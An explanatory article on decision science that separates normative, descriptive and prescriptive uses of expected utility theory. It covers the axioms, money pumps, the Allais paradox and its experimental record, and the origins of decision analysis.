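# The normative, descriptive and prescriptive distinction in decision science

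## Expected utility and the three questions asked of it

Decision science is the study of choice, especially between options whose results are uncertain. Economists, psychologists, statisticians and philosophers contribute to it, and they ask three questions. The normative question is how an ideally rational agent would choose. The descriptive question is how people do choose. The prescriptive question is what would help real people, with their limited time and patience, to choose better.

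Expected utility theory has been used to answer all three questions. It began as a rule for valuing gambles and became economists' standard model of behaviour under risk. It also underlies decision analysis, the professional practice of helping clients with hard choices. Whether it is a good theory depends a great deal on which question it is meant to answer.

### Lotteries and utilities

The theory's basic object is a lottery, which is a list of possible outcomes, each with a probability, where the probabilities add up to 1. A coin toss that pays 50 or 150 dollars is a lottery, and so is an operation if the surgeon can assign a probability to each possible outcome.

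In the seventeenth century Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat valued a money lottery at its expected value, the average of the payoffs weighted by their probabilities. A coin toss that pays either 50 or 150 dollars has an expected value of ½ × 50 + ½ × 150 = 100 dollars. By this measure it is exactly as good as 100 dollars in hand, yet most people would take the 100 dollars and, as Buchak remarks in *Decision Theory*, do not seem irrational for it. Nicolas Bernoulli found a more dramatic case. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and pays 1 dollar if that happens on the first toss, 2 dollars on the second, 4 on the third, and so on. Every possible length of the game adds half a dollar to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite, but hardly anyone would pay more than a modest sum to play.

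Daniel Bernoulli and Gabriel Cramer independently proposed the remedy, which was to average something other than money. A utility is a number that stands for how much an outcome is worth to the person who gets it. The expected utility of a lottery L, with outcomes x₁ to xₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ, is

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

Bernoulli took utility to be the logarithm of a person's total wealth, so each further dollar adds less utility than the one before. Suppose a person will own only what she gets from the coin toss or the certain 100 dollars. In base-10 logarithms, 50 dollars has a utility of about 1.70 and 150 dollars about 2.18, so the toss has an expected utility of about 1.94. The certain 100 dollars has a utility of 2, so she takes it. Her certainty equivalent for the toss, the sure amount she values exactly as much as the gamble, is about 87 dollars, which also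 has a utility of 1.94. Logarithmic utility also gives the infinite game a finite value. Machina, in *Choice Under Uncertainty*, puts its certainty equivalent at about 9 dollars for a player who starts with 50,000 dollars.

Bernoulli assumed that everyone has the same utility curve for money. That is hard to believe, and the curve doesn't cover outcomes such as a career or a year of good health. The modern theory allows each person a different utility function. But few people could write theirs down, so theorists needed another way to determine their utilities.

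### The axioms and what follows from them

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern supplied one in the 1940s by starting from preferences. Write L ≽ M when an agent likes lottery L at least as much as lottery M, and L ≻ M when she strictly prefers it. Write pL + (1 − p)N for a mixture, the lottery that yields L with probability p and N otherwise. The usual modern version of their result rests on four axioms:

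- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries. L ≽ M or M ≽ L, and if both hold she is indifferent.
- Transitivity: her rankings chain together. If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Continuity: small enough changes of probability do not overturn a strict preference. If L ≻ M ≻ N, there are numbers p and q strictly between 0 and 1 such that pL + (1 − p)N ≻ M ≻ qL + (1 − q)N.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged. For every N and every p strictly between 0 and 1, L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N.

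Completeness has many critics. Steele and Stefánsson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Decision Theory*, report the common objection that rationality constrains the judgements a person has but does not require her to have one about everything. Someone who cannot rank an apple against an orange need not be indifferent between them. Adding a penny to the apple would make her prefer it if she were indifferent, but may change nothing if she has no ranking. Most decision theorists require only that it be possible to fill the gaps in her preferences without breaking the other rules.

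Continuity is a substantive assumption when N is something terrible. If L is a slightly better lunch than M and N is death, the axiom implies that some risk of death is small enough to be worth taking for the better lunch. People act consistently with this when they cross a busy road to eat somewhere nicer.

Machina gives the standard argument for independence using a coin toss. Before the toss, the agent asks for either L or M. If the coin lands heads, she gets the one she asked for, and if it lands tails, she gets N regardless. Her request matters only if the coin lands heads, which leaves her with a plain choice between L and M, so she should ask for the one she would have picked without the coin.

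The theorem, as Levine (2026) states it in *Math for AI Safety*, is that whenever preferences satisfy all four axioms there is a function u from outcomes to numbers such that

L ≽ M if and only if EU(L) ≥ EU(M).

This u is unique except for its zero and unit, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit are two scales for one temperature. If u represents a person's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a. The converse of the theorem also holds, because anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies the axioms. An observer could therefore work out a person's utilities from her choices between pairs of lotteries, without relying on introspection. The theorem shows that someone who satisfies the axioms ranks lotteries as if she had calculated their expected utilities, but not that she calculates anything. It also gives her no reason to satisfy the axioms. As Buchak points out, the theorem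 is useful in argument because people who disagree about maximising expected utility can debate the axioms instead, which are easier to think about one at a time.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries have given probabilities, but most decisions in life do not. The statistician Leonard Savage addressed this in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), where preferences are among acts, and an act is a rule that assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. In his example, a cook is deciding whether to break a sixth egg into an omelette without being told the odds that it is rotten. Breaking the egg leads to a six-egg omelette if it is good and no omelette if it is rotten. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences among acts satisfy his axioms, they determine both a utility function and a single probability function, and the agent ranks acts by the expected utility calculated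 from the two. The probabilities are derived from preferences between bets. For example, a person who would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if it stays dry is treating rain as more likely.

Savage's counterpart of independence is the sure-thing principle. Jeffrey, in *The Sure Thing Principle*, quotes Savage's example of a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republican would win the coming election, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrat would win. He should therefore buy it without knowing who will win. Formally, if two acts lead to the same outcome whenever some event fails to occur, replacing that shared outcome with any other in both acts must not change the preference between them. Independence and the sure-thing principle are closely related, but Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, stresses that they are not mathematically equivalent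 and that the early disputants often conflated them.

### Paying to go round in a circle

One well-known argument for obeying the axioms is that anyone who violates them can be exploited by a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to an agent with incoherent preferences but together leave the agent worse off for certain. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with an example set in 1955. A candidate holds contract A, a full professorship at 5,000 dollars. Contract B is an associate professorship at 5,500, and contract C is an assistant professorship at 6,000. She prefers A to B and B to C because each higher rank means only slightly lower pay, but she prefers C to A because the difference in pay is much larger. The dean charges her 20 dollars to swap A for C, another 20 to swap C for B, and another 20 to swap B for A. She accepts each trade and ends up with her original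 contract and 60 dollars less.

A candidate who knew the whole sequence of trades in advance would not complete it. She would see that once she held B she would pay to return to A, so accepting B would leave her with A and less money. She prefers C to that, so she would take C and refuse the next trade.

Gustafsson's repair changes the order of the offers. The dean first proposes that she pay 20 dollars to keep A and receive no further offers. If she declines, he will offer to swap A for B at no charge, and if she declines that too, to swap A for C. She reasons backwards. At the last offer she would take C over A, so at the middle offer she would be choosing between B and C, and would take B. The opening choice is therefore between B and A less 20 dollars, and she pays if she prefers A to B by more than 20 dollars. Foresight does not protect her, because it leads her to pay for A when she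 could have kept it for nothing by refusing all three offers.

The argument is about what her preferences would commit her to in a possible situation. Gustafsson says it is not meant to show that such preferences are likely to harm anyone. His book also gives money pumps against violations of completeness and independence, but for continuity it gives only an argument that is almost a money pump.

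### The Allais gambles

The best-known challenge to the theory concerns independence. The French economist Maurice Allais devised it in 1952 and published it the next year. It consists of two choices, one between A and B and the other between C and D, with prizes in millions of francs:

| Gamble | Chance of 500 | Chance of 100 | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
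| C | 0 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| D | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |

Many people choose A over B, since a certain fortune seems too good to put at risk, and D over C, since 10 per cent is nearly as good as 11 and the prize is five times larger. No utility function allows both. Choosing A over B means that

u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.89u(100) + 0.01u(0),

and subtracting 0.89u(100) from each side leaves

0.11u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0).

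Choosing D over C means that

0.10u(500) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(100) + 0.89u(0),

and subtracting 0.89u(0) from each side leaves

0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(100).

The two results contradict each other. The algebra holds whatever the shape of u, so the contradiction remains even if these people are very cautious or care little for money beyond the first hundred million.

Mongin shows how the Allais pair comes to be blamed on independence. Let ℓ be a lottery that pays 500 with probability 10/11 and otherwise nothing. A is an 11 per cent chance of 100 mixed with an 89 per cent chance of 100, and B is an 11 per cent chance of ℓ mixed with an 89 per cent chance of 100. C and D are the same two mixtures with nothing in place of 100 in the 89 per cent part. Independence implies that the 89 per cent part should not matter, so both choices should depend only on whether the agent prefers 100 to ℓ.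 This step also assumes that people treat a two-stage lottery and its one-stage equivalent as the same thing, so an experiment that finds the Allais pair may show a failure of that assumption rather than of independence.

In five early studies that Mongin reviews, between 27 and 61 per cent of subjects violated expected utility theory. In 1989 John Conlisk asked 236 people to choose between gambles like Allais's, with large imaginary prizes. Of these, 43.6 per cent chose A and D, the Allais pair, 6.8 per cent chose B and C, the opposite violation, and 49.6 per cent chose consistently with the theory. That last figure is little evidence for the theory, because about half the answers would be consistent if people chose by flipping a coin. But coin-flipping would not explain why people chose A and D about six times as often as B and C.

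However, Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022) pooled 81 experiments in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* and called the pattern "a fragile empirical finding". Among the results they list, only 4.1 per cent of 49 people chose the Allais pair in Conlisk's pilot with small real payoffs, and 10.8 per cent did when he laid out the large gambles in three steps. Yet a low rate of Allais pairs does not always support expected utility. In one experiment with real money by Baillon and colleagues, 3.2 per cent chose the Allais pair and 56.2 per cent chose its opposite, which violates the theory just as much.

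Researchers also disagree about how to count violations in a related case, the common ratio effect. In one example, people choose between 3,000 dollars for certain and an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. Dividing both probabilities by four turns this into a choice between a 25 per cent chance of 3,000 and a 20 per cent chance of 4,000. An expected utility maximiser who takes the sure sum must also take the 25 per cent chance, but many people switch. McGranaghan and colleagues argued in 2024 that some switching would appear even if everyone's underlying preferences fitted the theory, because people who choose with some random error pick the worse option more often when the options are closer in value, and cutting the probabilities brings them closer.

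Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, respond with a stricter test. Error of this kind pulls choices towards an even split but not past it, so they look for cases where the majority choice changes. On that test, 41 per cent of 143 studies show the effect and 7 per cent show its reverse. In McGranaghan and colleagues' data, which cover a wider range of payoffs and probabilities, the figures are 10 per cent each. Noise therefore does not account for the effect, but experimenters have tended to test the payoffs and probabilities at which the effect is strongest.

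### What a violation refutes

Suppose someone deliberately chooses A and D. Expected utility theory, with outcomes understood as sums of money, then fails to describe her choices. The obvious way to save the theory is to describe the outcomes in more detail. Perhaps she finds it worse to end up with nothing after turning down a certain fortune than after taking a long shot. The two zeros in the algebra then have different utilities, and the contradiction disappears. Redescribing the outcomes this way is sometimes fair, since people do mind such things. But without some limit on it, no choice could ever count as a violation, and the theory would no longer describe anything.

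Showing that many people violate the theory does much less damage to it as an ideal than as a description, just as common mistakes in long division don't discredit arithmetic. But Mongin's historical study shows that Allais presented the choices in his gambles as ones a prudent and rational person would make, and so as an objection to the ideal itself, which Savage defended against him. The now standard reading, that the gambles are only evidence about behaviour, dates from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in 1979.

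So the same pair of choices can count against expected utility theory as a description, as an ideal, or, if it is legitimate to describe the outcomes more finely, as neither. The formulas alone don't determine which. Vareman (2008), in *Norms and Descriptions*, looked for a feature that makes a theory itself normative or descriptive and found no obvious one, because the difference lies in how people use the theory. Bell, Raiffa and Tversky (1988), in *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making*, hold that an argument against a normative model need not be an argument against a descriptive one. An adviser also needs to know whether working through the theory would make this particular person better able to choose, which the Allais pair does not show.

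Many writers use "normative" and "prescriptive" as synonyms, which can mislead readers of this literature. Machina calls the coin argument for independence "prescriptive", though it concerns what is rational, not what would help anyone. Bell and colleagues distinguish the two terms, but they say in a footnote that they do so only for their own chapter and are not trying to change common usage.

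## The three-way distinction and the case for it

Bell and colleagues separated "prescriptive" from "normative" because neither normative theory nor psychology served the people they wanted to help. Normative theorists study an imaginary agent who has no anxieties and never tires of calculating, and psychologists can record what people do without wanting to change it. The clients in the 1988 chapter are ordinary people who have never thought about how they decide, or who have thought about it but cannot carry out the procedure they would like to follow. They often have competing aims, so even a private decision is a compromise.

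The question was how such people could choose better "in a way that does not do violence to their deep cognitive concerns". Good advice then depends on the person receiving it, whereas the axioms of expected utility theory are the same for everybody. Bell and colleagues say that some people should carry on as they are, because a new method might interfere with thinking that already works, and that others should break the problem into parts and get expert advice on the parts they know least about.

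### Three tests

Bell and colleagues judge a descriptive model by its empirical validity (how well it fits the choices people make). They judge a normative model by its theoretical adequacy (whether it is an acceptable ideal of rational choice) and a prescriptive model by its pragmatic value (whether it helps people decide better). They admit that all three tests are hard to apply.

Stochastic dominance is their example of how the three tests come apart. One lottery stochastically dominates another if, for every size of prize, it gives at least as good a chance of winning that much or more, and for some size a better chance. Suppose lottery L pays 100 dollars with probability 0.5, 50 dollars with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing, while M pays 100 with probability 0.4, 50 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. Both give a 0.8 chance of at least 50 dollars, but L gives a better chance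 of 100, so L dominates M. The difference in expected utility is

EU(L) − EU(M) = 0.1u(100) − 0.1u(50),

which is positive for anyone who prefers more money to less, however cautious she is.

Hardly anyone would defend choosing M. Even Allais included respect for stochastic dominance in his minimal definition of rationality, as Małecka (2019) recounts in *The normative decision theory in economics*. A theory that recommended M would therefore fail as a normative model. Yet people do sometimes choose dominated lotteries, particularly when the wording makes the dominance hard to see, so a descriptive model has to allow for such choices. A prescriptive analyst would treat them as mistakes to prevent, perhaps by setting out the two lotteries so that the client can compare them prize by prize.

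The phrase "a failure of dominance" is easy to misread. A normative model fails if it recommends a dominated option, but people choosing dominated options is not evidence against it.

### Mr Johnson's invented option

Dominance is an easy case for an adviser, because almost everyone who sees the mistake wants to correct it. Bell and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a character called Mr Johnson has narrowed his choice to A and C but cannot decide because they differ in so many ways. His analyst describes a hypothetical option B, chosen so that Johnson can easily say he prefers A to B and B to C. If Johnson also thinks his preferences should be transitive, he can conclude that he prefers A to C.

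The chapter leaves the options abstract, but suppose A is a job in a distant city that pays $90,000 and C is a job near Johnson's family that pays $70,000. The analyst introduces B, a job in the distant city that pays $78,000. A is obviously better than B because it pays more and is otherwise the same. The analyst then asks whether Johnson would move away for $8,000 more than C pays. If he says yes, A looks like the clear choice, since it pays $20,000 more than C.

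This device is prescriptive. The analyst took the norm of transitivity, noticed that Johnson finds some comparisons easier than others, and came up with B. The device isn't descriptive, because Johnson wasn't using it himself, and it isn't normative, because transitivity doesn't require anyone to invent options.

Bell and colleagues then warn that Johnson may not really prefer A, and that "magic mirrors" may have led him to think so. They suggest trying the trick in reverse, with an option D such that he prefers C to D and D to A. For example, D could be a job near his family at 65,000 dollars, which is less than C pays. When Johnson chooses between D and A, he now has his family in mind, and he may say that 25,000 dollars is not worth leaving them for, although 8,000 was enough a few minutes ago. He then prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. Transitivity implies that at least one of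 these preferences must change, but not which one.

If the analyst looks for such a D and finds none, the case for A is stronger, but its strength depends on how thorough the search was. An analyst who stops at B has found one route to A and doesn't know whether another leads to C.

Even careful people can form circles like this. Different pairs of options draw attention to different features, as they did with the jobs. Bell and colleagues also describe a person who consults three experts and follows the majority. The first expert ranks the options A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each ranking is transitive, but two of the three experts prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The same could happen within one person who wants several things at once.

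### Utilities built during the analysis

Bell and colleagues think that people do not have a complete and orderly set of preferences before the analysis. If so, there may have been no fact about which job Johnson preferred. Most people's preferences violate the axioms, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not show that they have a utility function for an analyst to uncover. The chapter calls it "a Platonic myth" that utilities and probabilities lie hidden in the client until the analyst reveals them. Economists may find the myth convenient for a rough model of a market, but someone advising one person cannot rely on it.

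Prescriptive analysts therefore use the theory in reverse. They start from a few simple, hypothetical comparisons rather than deriving utilities from a complete ranking. The analyst points out where the client's answers conflict and asks the client to reconsider until the answers are consistent. This gradually produces probabilities and utilities, which the client must then trust to guide the real choice. Bell and colleagues call this a leap of faith. Psychologists call preferences formed during the questioning "constructed preferences".

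The chapter supports this thesis partly with experiments showing that preferences shift and partly with anecdotes. One decision maker had already made up his mind and asked for a systematic analysis of his values only to help him argue for his choice, but the analysis changed his opinion. But this anecdote fits both the idea that he constructed what he wanted and the idea that he discovered it. Bell and colleagues add that other clients only become more confused the longer they reflect, and that some give answers that are consistent but not "intrinsically truthful".

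That last phrase is hard to reconcile with the talk of a myth. If no utilities existed beforehand, it is unclear what an answer could be untruthful to. The most sensible reading is probably that Johnson has no complete ranking of jobs but does have definite attachments and fears, which an analysis can misrepresent. His constructed utilities can then be wrong even though there was no earlier set for them to match.

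Bell and colleagues are much less tolerant about beliefs. Many people judge a nuclear war that begins with a terrorist act to be more probable than a nuclear war of any kind. No assignment of probabilities allows this, because the second category includes the first. Bell and colleagues respond bluntly, "we theorists are not going to change, let the subjects shape up!"

Incoherent utilities can come from muddled thinking, but they may also arise because the analyst has left out something that matters. In the chapter's example, Ms Smith's earlier answers imply that she should prefer an even chance of 10,000 dollars or nothing to a certain 2,000. She says she would take the 2,000, because she would feel terrible if she gambled and got nothing. Before adding this regret to the description of the outcome, Bell and colleagues would ask her how much she would pay to be rid of it. They would also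 ask whether she has considered her delight if she won, and her doubts if she took the 2,000 and gave up a gamble worth 5,000 on average. She may find that the regret is smaller than it seemed. If it is still large, the framework probably has to account for it.

Bell and colleagues had met the same problem in the classroom. Instructors at Harvard Business School made students think about total wealth instead of gains and losses, to protect them from a known illusion. Bell and colleagues doubt that it can be right to force students to think one way when they feel another, and would prefer to make them aware of the conflict and let them choose.

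There is a good reason for treating beliefs more strictly. Beliefs about dice or diseases can be false, and nothing comparable is true of a dislike of regret. But even with beliefs, coherence settles less than the chapter's tone implies. Brown (1989), in *Toward a Prescriptive Science and Technology of Decision Aiding*, makes the point with Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Suppose a doctor thinks that a patient has a 10 per cent chance of a disease. She also thinks that a test comes out positive in 80 per cent of people who have it and 20 per cent of people who don't. After a positive result, the probability should be

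(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.31.

But when she sees the result, her own judgement is 60 per cent. Her beliefs are incoherent, so she has to revise the 60 per cent, the original 10 per cent or her view of the test. Bayes's rule relates the numbers to one another but doesn't show which one is mistaken. An adviser has to judge which of her opinions deserves the most trust.

### Philosophy, psychology and engineering

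In *The point of normative models in judgment and decision making* (2012), the psychologist Jonathan Baron counts three independently developed versions of the three-way distinction: Anthony Freeling's in 1984, his own in 1985 and that of Bell and colleagues in their 1988 volume. Freeling stayed closest to a single theory, decision analysis. He held that conforming to it is necessary but not sufficient for rationality, and that it becomes useful for prescription once an analyst has good ways of obtaining judgements and checks how far the advice changes when they do.

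Baron instead divides the work among philosophers, psychologists and designers. Philosophers, in a broad sense, justify the standards. Psychologists find out how and why people fall short of them. Prescription is a kind of engineering, in which designers use the standards and the psychologists' findings to make something that improves decisions. The result may be a formal method, a course, or a well-chosen default, such as enrolling new employees in a diversified pension fund unless they ask for something else.

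In *Nonconsequentialist decisions* (1994), Baron describes a line of research that covers all three stages. Ritov and Baron asked people to imagine that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but might kill some children. By the standard Baron defends, that only consequences matter, parents should accept any vaccine that kills fewer than 10 in 10,000. Most subjects set their limit well below 9 in 10,000, and the average limit in this reluctant group was about 5. Some explained that they would be more responsible for a death from the vaccine than for a death from flu. Baron later found that the reluctance largely disappeared when he presented a Golden Rule argument that each of us would want others to choose the lower risk for us.

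This counts as an improvement only if Baron's standard is correct. Someone who believes that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one will think Baron talked people out of a reasonable scruple. The test of pragmatic value therefore depends on a normative judgement about which decisions are better.

Baron has a separate reason for keeping each pair of categories apart. If theorists justify their norms by what people do, because they assume people are rational, they will conclude that nobody needs help. He suspects that economists made this mistake for a long time. If designers ignore how people actually think, they try to fix problems that people do not have. For instance, many creativity programmes taught people to think more freely, although the evidence showed that a lack of free thinking was not a common problem.

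He argues for separating norms from advice on the grounds that expected utility is the standard for a good choice, but calculating it takes time, and time has value. Suppose that a full calculation would raise the expected utility of a choice by g, compared with a rule of thumb, but that the time and effort of calculating would lower it by c. If c is greater than g, a person who uses the norm as a procedure ends up with less expected utility than if she had used the rule of thumb.

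She could include the time and effort of thinking in the calculation, a possibility that Bell and colleagues consider. Counting these among the utilities may justify what Herbert Simon called satisficing, which means searching only until one finds an option that is good enough. But the enlarged problem is harder than the original one, so an adviser may still do better to recommend the rule of thumb. The norm remains a standard for judging decisions but does not become a usable method. Baron notes that a short version of a norm can sometimes save time. For example, someone facing a public decision can ask which option has the best results overall, taking everyone into account, and the answer is often easy.

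Brown ran into the problem in practice. His consulting firm had worked with the statistician Dennis Lindley on a Bayesian method for reconciling a client's conflicting estimates of the same quantity. To use it, clients had to state probabilities about the accuracy of their own judgements, and "too few humans (including statisticians)" could do so. The firm turned to a cruder procedure, in which clients changed any of their inputs they liked, watching the gap between the results, until the results agreed. This produces coherence, but Brown admits that it takes some luck for clients to change the inputs they were least sure of.

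From experiences like this he concluded that decision aiding needed a science of its own, related to normative and descriptive research much as engineering is related to mathematics and physics. He wanted researchers to build a tool, test it on realistic problems, rebuild it and test it again. One of his examples is an aid for submarine commanders, which combined several estimates of the distance to a target. The first version assumed that errors followed a normal distribution. In the simplest case, with two independent estimates whose error variances are v₁ and v₂, the variance v of the combined estimate is given by

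1/v = 1/v₁ + 1/v₂.

The formula does not include the distance between the two estimates. Navy personnel who tried the aid objected that the combined figure should be much less certain when the estimates were far apart. They were right, because wide disagreement is a sign that at least one source is less accurate than it seemed. Lindley rebuilt the model with a different distribution that allowed for this. The users' intuition led to a correction in the mathematics, which is hard to reconcile with the view that theorists set standards and everyone else falls short of them.

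Brown would judge a decision aid by its soundness, its cost and whether people will accept it. Logical coherence is only one part of soundness, which also includes such things as the quality of the information used. A method with logical flaws might therefore be worth using if it improves on unaided intuition. Brown's possible example is the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a popular way of weighting criteria by comparing them two at a time. He admits that analysts like himself had tended to look down on it.

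He was not neutral, since research of this kind made up more than half of his firm's work. But he plausibly explains that others neglected it because universities reward general results within a single discipline, while clients pay for methods that already work. *A re-examination of the normative-descriptive distinction in decision analysis* (1989), a note in the same volume, argues that practical guidelines are principles in their own right and can be placed alongside the axioms. It objects to treating prescription as a norm that an analyst has weakened to allow for human limitations.

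### Theories and their uses

All these writers treat normative and descriptive models as different kinds of thing. *Norms and Descriptions* challenged that view in 2008, and Małecka develops a similar objection for expected utility theory. She considers two defences of the label "normative". The first is that the axioms define rational choice. She replies that a definition only states what rationality is and does not direct anyone to be rational. The second is that the axioms are an ideal that anyone who wants to be rational ought to follow. She replies that this "ought" depends on having the goal, and that a theory of altruistic behaviour would be normative in the same sense for anyone who wanted to be altruistic. In her view, money pumps do not change this, because they show only that coherence can be good for an agent. She concludes that theories can have normative uses and interpretations,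 but that there are no normative theories in science.

Her treatment of money pumps is open to dispute. Buchak reports another reading, on which the exploited agent's fault is that she values the same trades differently one by one and as a package. That would be a defect in her preferences even if nobody took her money. But this is a philosophical argument for obeying the axioms, and the theorem stays the same whether or not one accepts it. The objection succeeds on the narrower point that nothing in the mathematics makes the theorem a standard for anyone. Tversky made much the same point in 1975, in a passage that Małecka quotes. He held that the axioms become maxims of rational choice only under "an intended interpretation", which utility theory does not supply.

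The three tests need little change if we apply them to particular uses of a theory rather than to the theory as a whole. Bell and colleagues themselves introduce the tests as ways of evaluating three "functions" of choice models. They also describe how economists use an idealised model of rational agents as a first approximation to real behaviour, on the grounds that people who strayed too far from it would lose money and learn.

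The historian of economics Wade Hands has suggested that calling expected utility theory normative may have been a "defensive methodological move", made as the experimental evidence against it grew. Applying the tests to uses of a theory also prevents the label from protecting it against such evidence. If an economist uses the theory to predict which insurance people will buy, her predictions must be tested against what they buy, whatever she calls the theory.

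The test of theoretical adequacy is harder to apply than the test of fit. Elqayam and Evans (2011) argue that evidence can help decide between descriptive theories but not between rival norms. For example, the psychologist Peter Wason asked people which cards they needed to turn over to check an "if … then" rule. Most chose wrongly by classical logic, but their choices look reasonable if one treats the task as a problem about probability and information. More experiments of this kind would not show which standard was right.

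Małecka adds that researchers who take one norm for granted tend to explain only the choices that depart from it, although the same mental process may also produce the choices that conform to it. Gold, Colman and Pulford, replying to Elqayam and Evans, point out that normative theories have been useful starting points for descriptive ones, including behavioural game theory. Both claims can be true, since a useful starting point can also narrow what researchers look for.

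The list of uses may also be too short. Buchak describes an interpretive use, which goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in the 1920s. An interpreter assumes that a person more or less maximises expected utility, and infers her beliefs and desires from her choices. Suppose that someone usually takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is 50 per cent or more, but once leaves it at home when rain is almost certain. The interpreter looks for the coherent preferences closest to her actual ones and concludes that she dislikes getting wet more than she dislikes carrying an umbrella. A descriptive theorist would want a model that predicts such lapses, if they are regular, whereas the interpreter sets them aside because they don't reflect what the person wants.

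Interpreters can also change the description of the options. Buchak uses John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and staying home to visiting Rome, because Rome bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying home, because staying home would be cowardly. His preferences look circular unless staying home instead of visiting Rome and staying home instead of mountaineering count as different options. As with the Allais gambles, such redescription needs a limit. The philosopher Broome would allow a distinction only where it is rational to care about the difference, and James Dreier only where the person does care. Under either limit, a good interpretation has to make sense of the person while leaving it possible for her to be incoherent. The interpretive use therefore needs a fourth test, because this standard is not quite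 the same as fit with observed choices, an acceptable ideal or help with a decision.

It also conflicts with the claim that analysts build utilities, because an analyst who reads a client's utilities off her nearest coherent preferences treats them as something to find. Buchak concedes that the interpretive project is in trouble if people have no beliefs and desires that stay the same when a choice is presented differently. There is some evidence of such instability. In one study, many people's choice between two cancer treatments depended on whether they read about survivors or deaths. But hardly anyone faces that choice more than once, whereas the umbrella owner has had years to learn what she minds. Analysts probably find some utilities and build others, and build more when the decision is unfamiliar, as the decisions people take to an analyst often are.

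Philosophers mostly don't use a prescriptive category. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) gives the standard division as descriptive and normative. Buchak distinguishes between using a norm to guide one's own choices and using it to assess someone else's. Bermúdez treats these as separate roles, according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Decision Theory and Rationality*. This distinction captures part of Baron's argument, since the time and effort of calculating matter to the person who has to choose but not to a critic with plenty of time. It does not cover Mr Johnson's analyst, who is neither choosing for himself nor assessing Johnson's choices.

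The analyst's test is whether he helped, which requires some measure of a better decision. If the measure is whether Johnson's preferences now satisfy the axioms, the method passes almost automatically, because the analyst kept questioning him until they did. Johnson's satisfaction is not much more reliable, because he could be content even if magic mirrors had fooled him. Brown wanted researchers to test decision aids against events in the outside world, but he saw how hard that would be. Nobody can be sure what a client would have decided with a different method, or how that decision would have turned out.

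## How decision analysis is done

Analysts began advising clients before they had a good way to measure whether the advice helped. Their practice, decision analysis, took shape at Harvard and Stanford in the 1960s. Raiffa (2002), in *Decision Analysis*, describes coming to it through statistics. While teaching at Columbia University in the 1950s, he began to think standard methods, such as hypothesis tests, had little to do with making decisions. He also came to believe that a probability can express a person's judgement and need not be a long-run frequency. His colleagues were so hostile to this idea that he kept it to himself.

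At Harvard Business School, Raiffa met Robert Schlaifer, a classical Greek scholar who had taken over the statistics teaching when the school's only statistician retired. Schlaifer read the classic works on statistics, decided they were wrong, and taught his own version, which used managers' judgements as probabilities. Engineers and marketing specialists at DuPont and Ford supplied many such probabilities, although sceptics had told the two men that real experts would not. Many of the business students were bright but not mathematical, so Raiffa drew nearly every problem as a tree and became known as "Mr. Decision Tree".

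By 1964 he was teaching a course in decision analysis. Ronald Howard of Stanford had independently chosen the same name, which he used in print in 1966. The *Handbook of Decision Analysis* quotes Howard's definition of the field as a body of knowledge and professional practice for "the logical illumination of decision ...".

*Decision Analysis for the Professional* (McNamee and Celona, 2008), a textbook that draws heavily on Howard's work, calls decision analysis normative, meaning that it logically extends the way most people decide in simple situations to complicated ones. In Bell and colleagues' terms, this is prescriptive, because analysts use the norm to help a client.

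### From a muddle to a tree

Raiffa came to think that his own 1968 textbook had "missed the boat". He had been so absorbed in the mathematics that he neglected how to identify a problem, work out what the client wants and come up with options. *Decision Analysis for Practitioners*, by Lawrence Phillips of the London School of Economics, shows how complicated a problem can be at the start. The managing director of a British manufacturer hired Phillips because the board had spent 11 months rejecting any change to its best-selling product, which had nearly killed a user. The director feared that the government might ban the product, which brought in 70 per cent of revenue, and knew that new technology might make it obsolete anyway. The analysis therefore had to consider whether to replace the product as well as whether to redesign it.

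McNamee and Celona organise this stage around what the client could do, what the client knows and what the client wants. Suppose a small firm has developed a product. It can launch the product itself, in which case it would gain $900,000 if the product succeeds and lose $200,000 if it fails, or it can license the design to a larger company for a guaranteed $200,000. The firm puts the probability of success at 0.4.

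An analyst would first ask whether these are the only options. The firm might launch in one city to begin with, or accept a smaller fee plus a royalty. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that people can spend so long comparing their options that they never look for better ones, but add that a careful comparison sometimes suggests new options.

The analyst also has to separate what the firm controls from what it doesn't. *Decision Theory Made Relevant* (Gilboa, Rouziou and Sibony, 2018) gives the example of insuring a house against fire. If the owner can take precautions, "fire" and "no fire" are not proper states of the world, because her own actions affect which one occurs. The states have to be more elaborate, such as "a fire breaks out whatever she does" and "a fire breaks out only if she takes no precautions".

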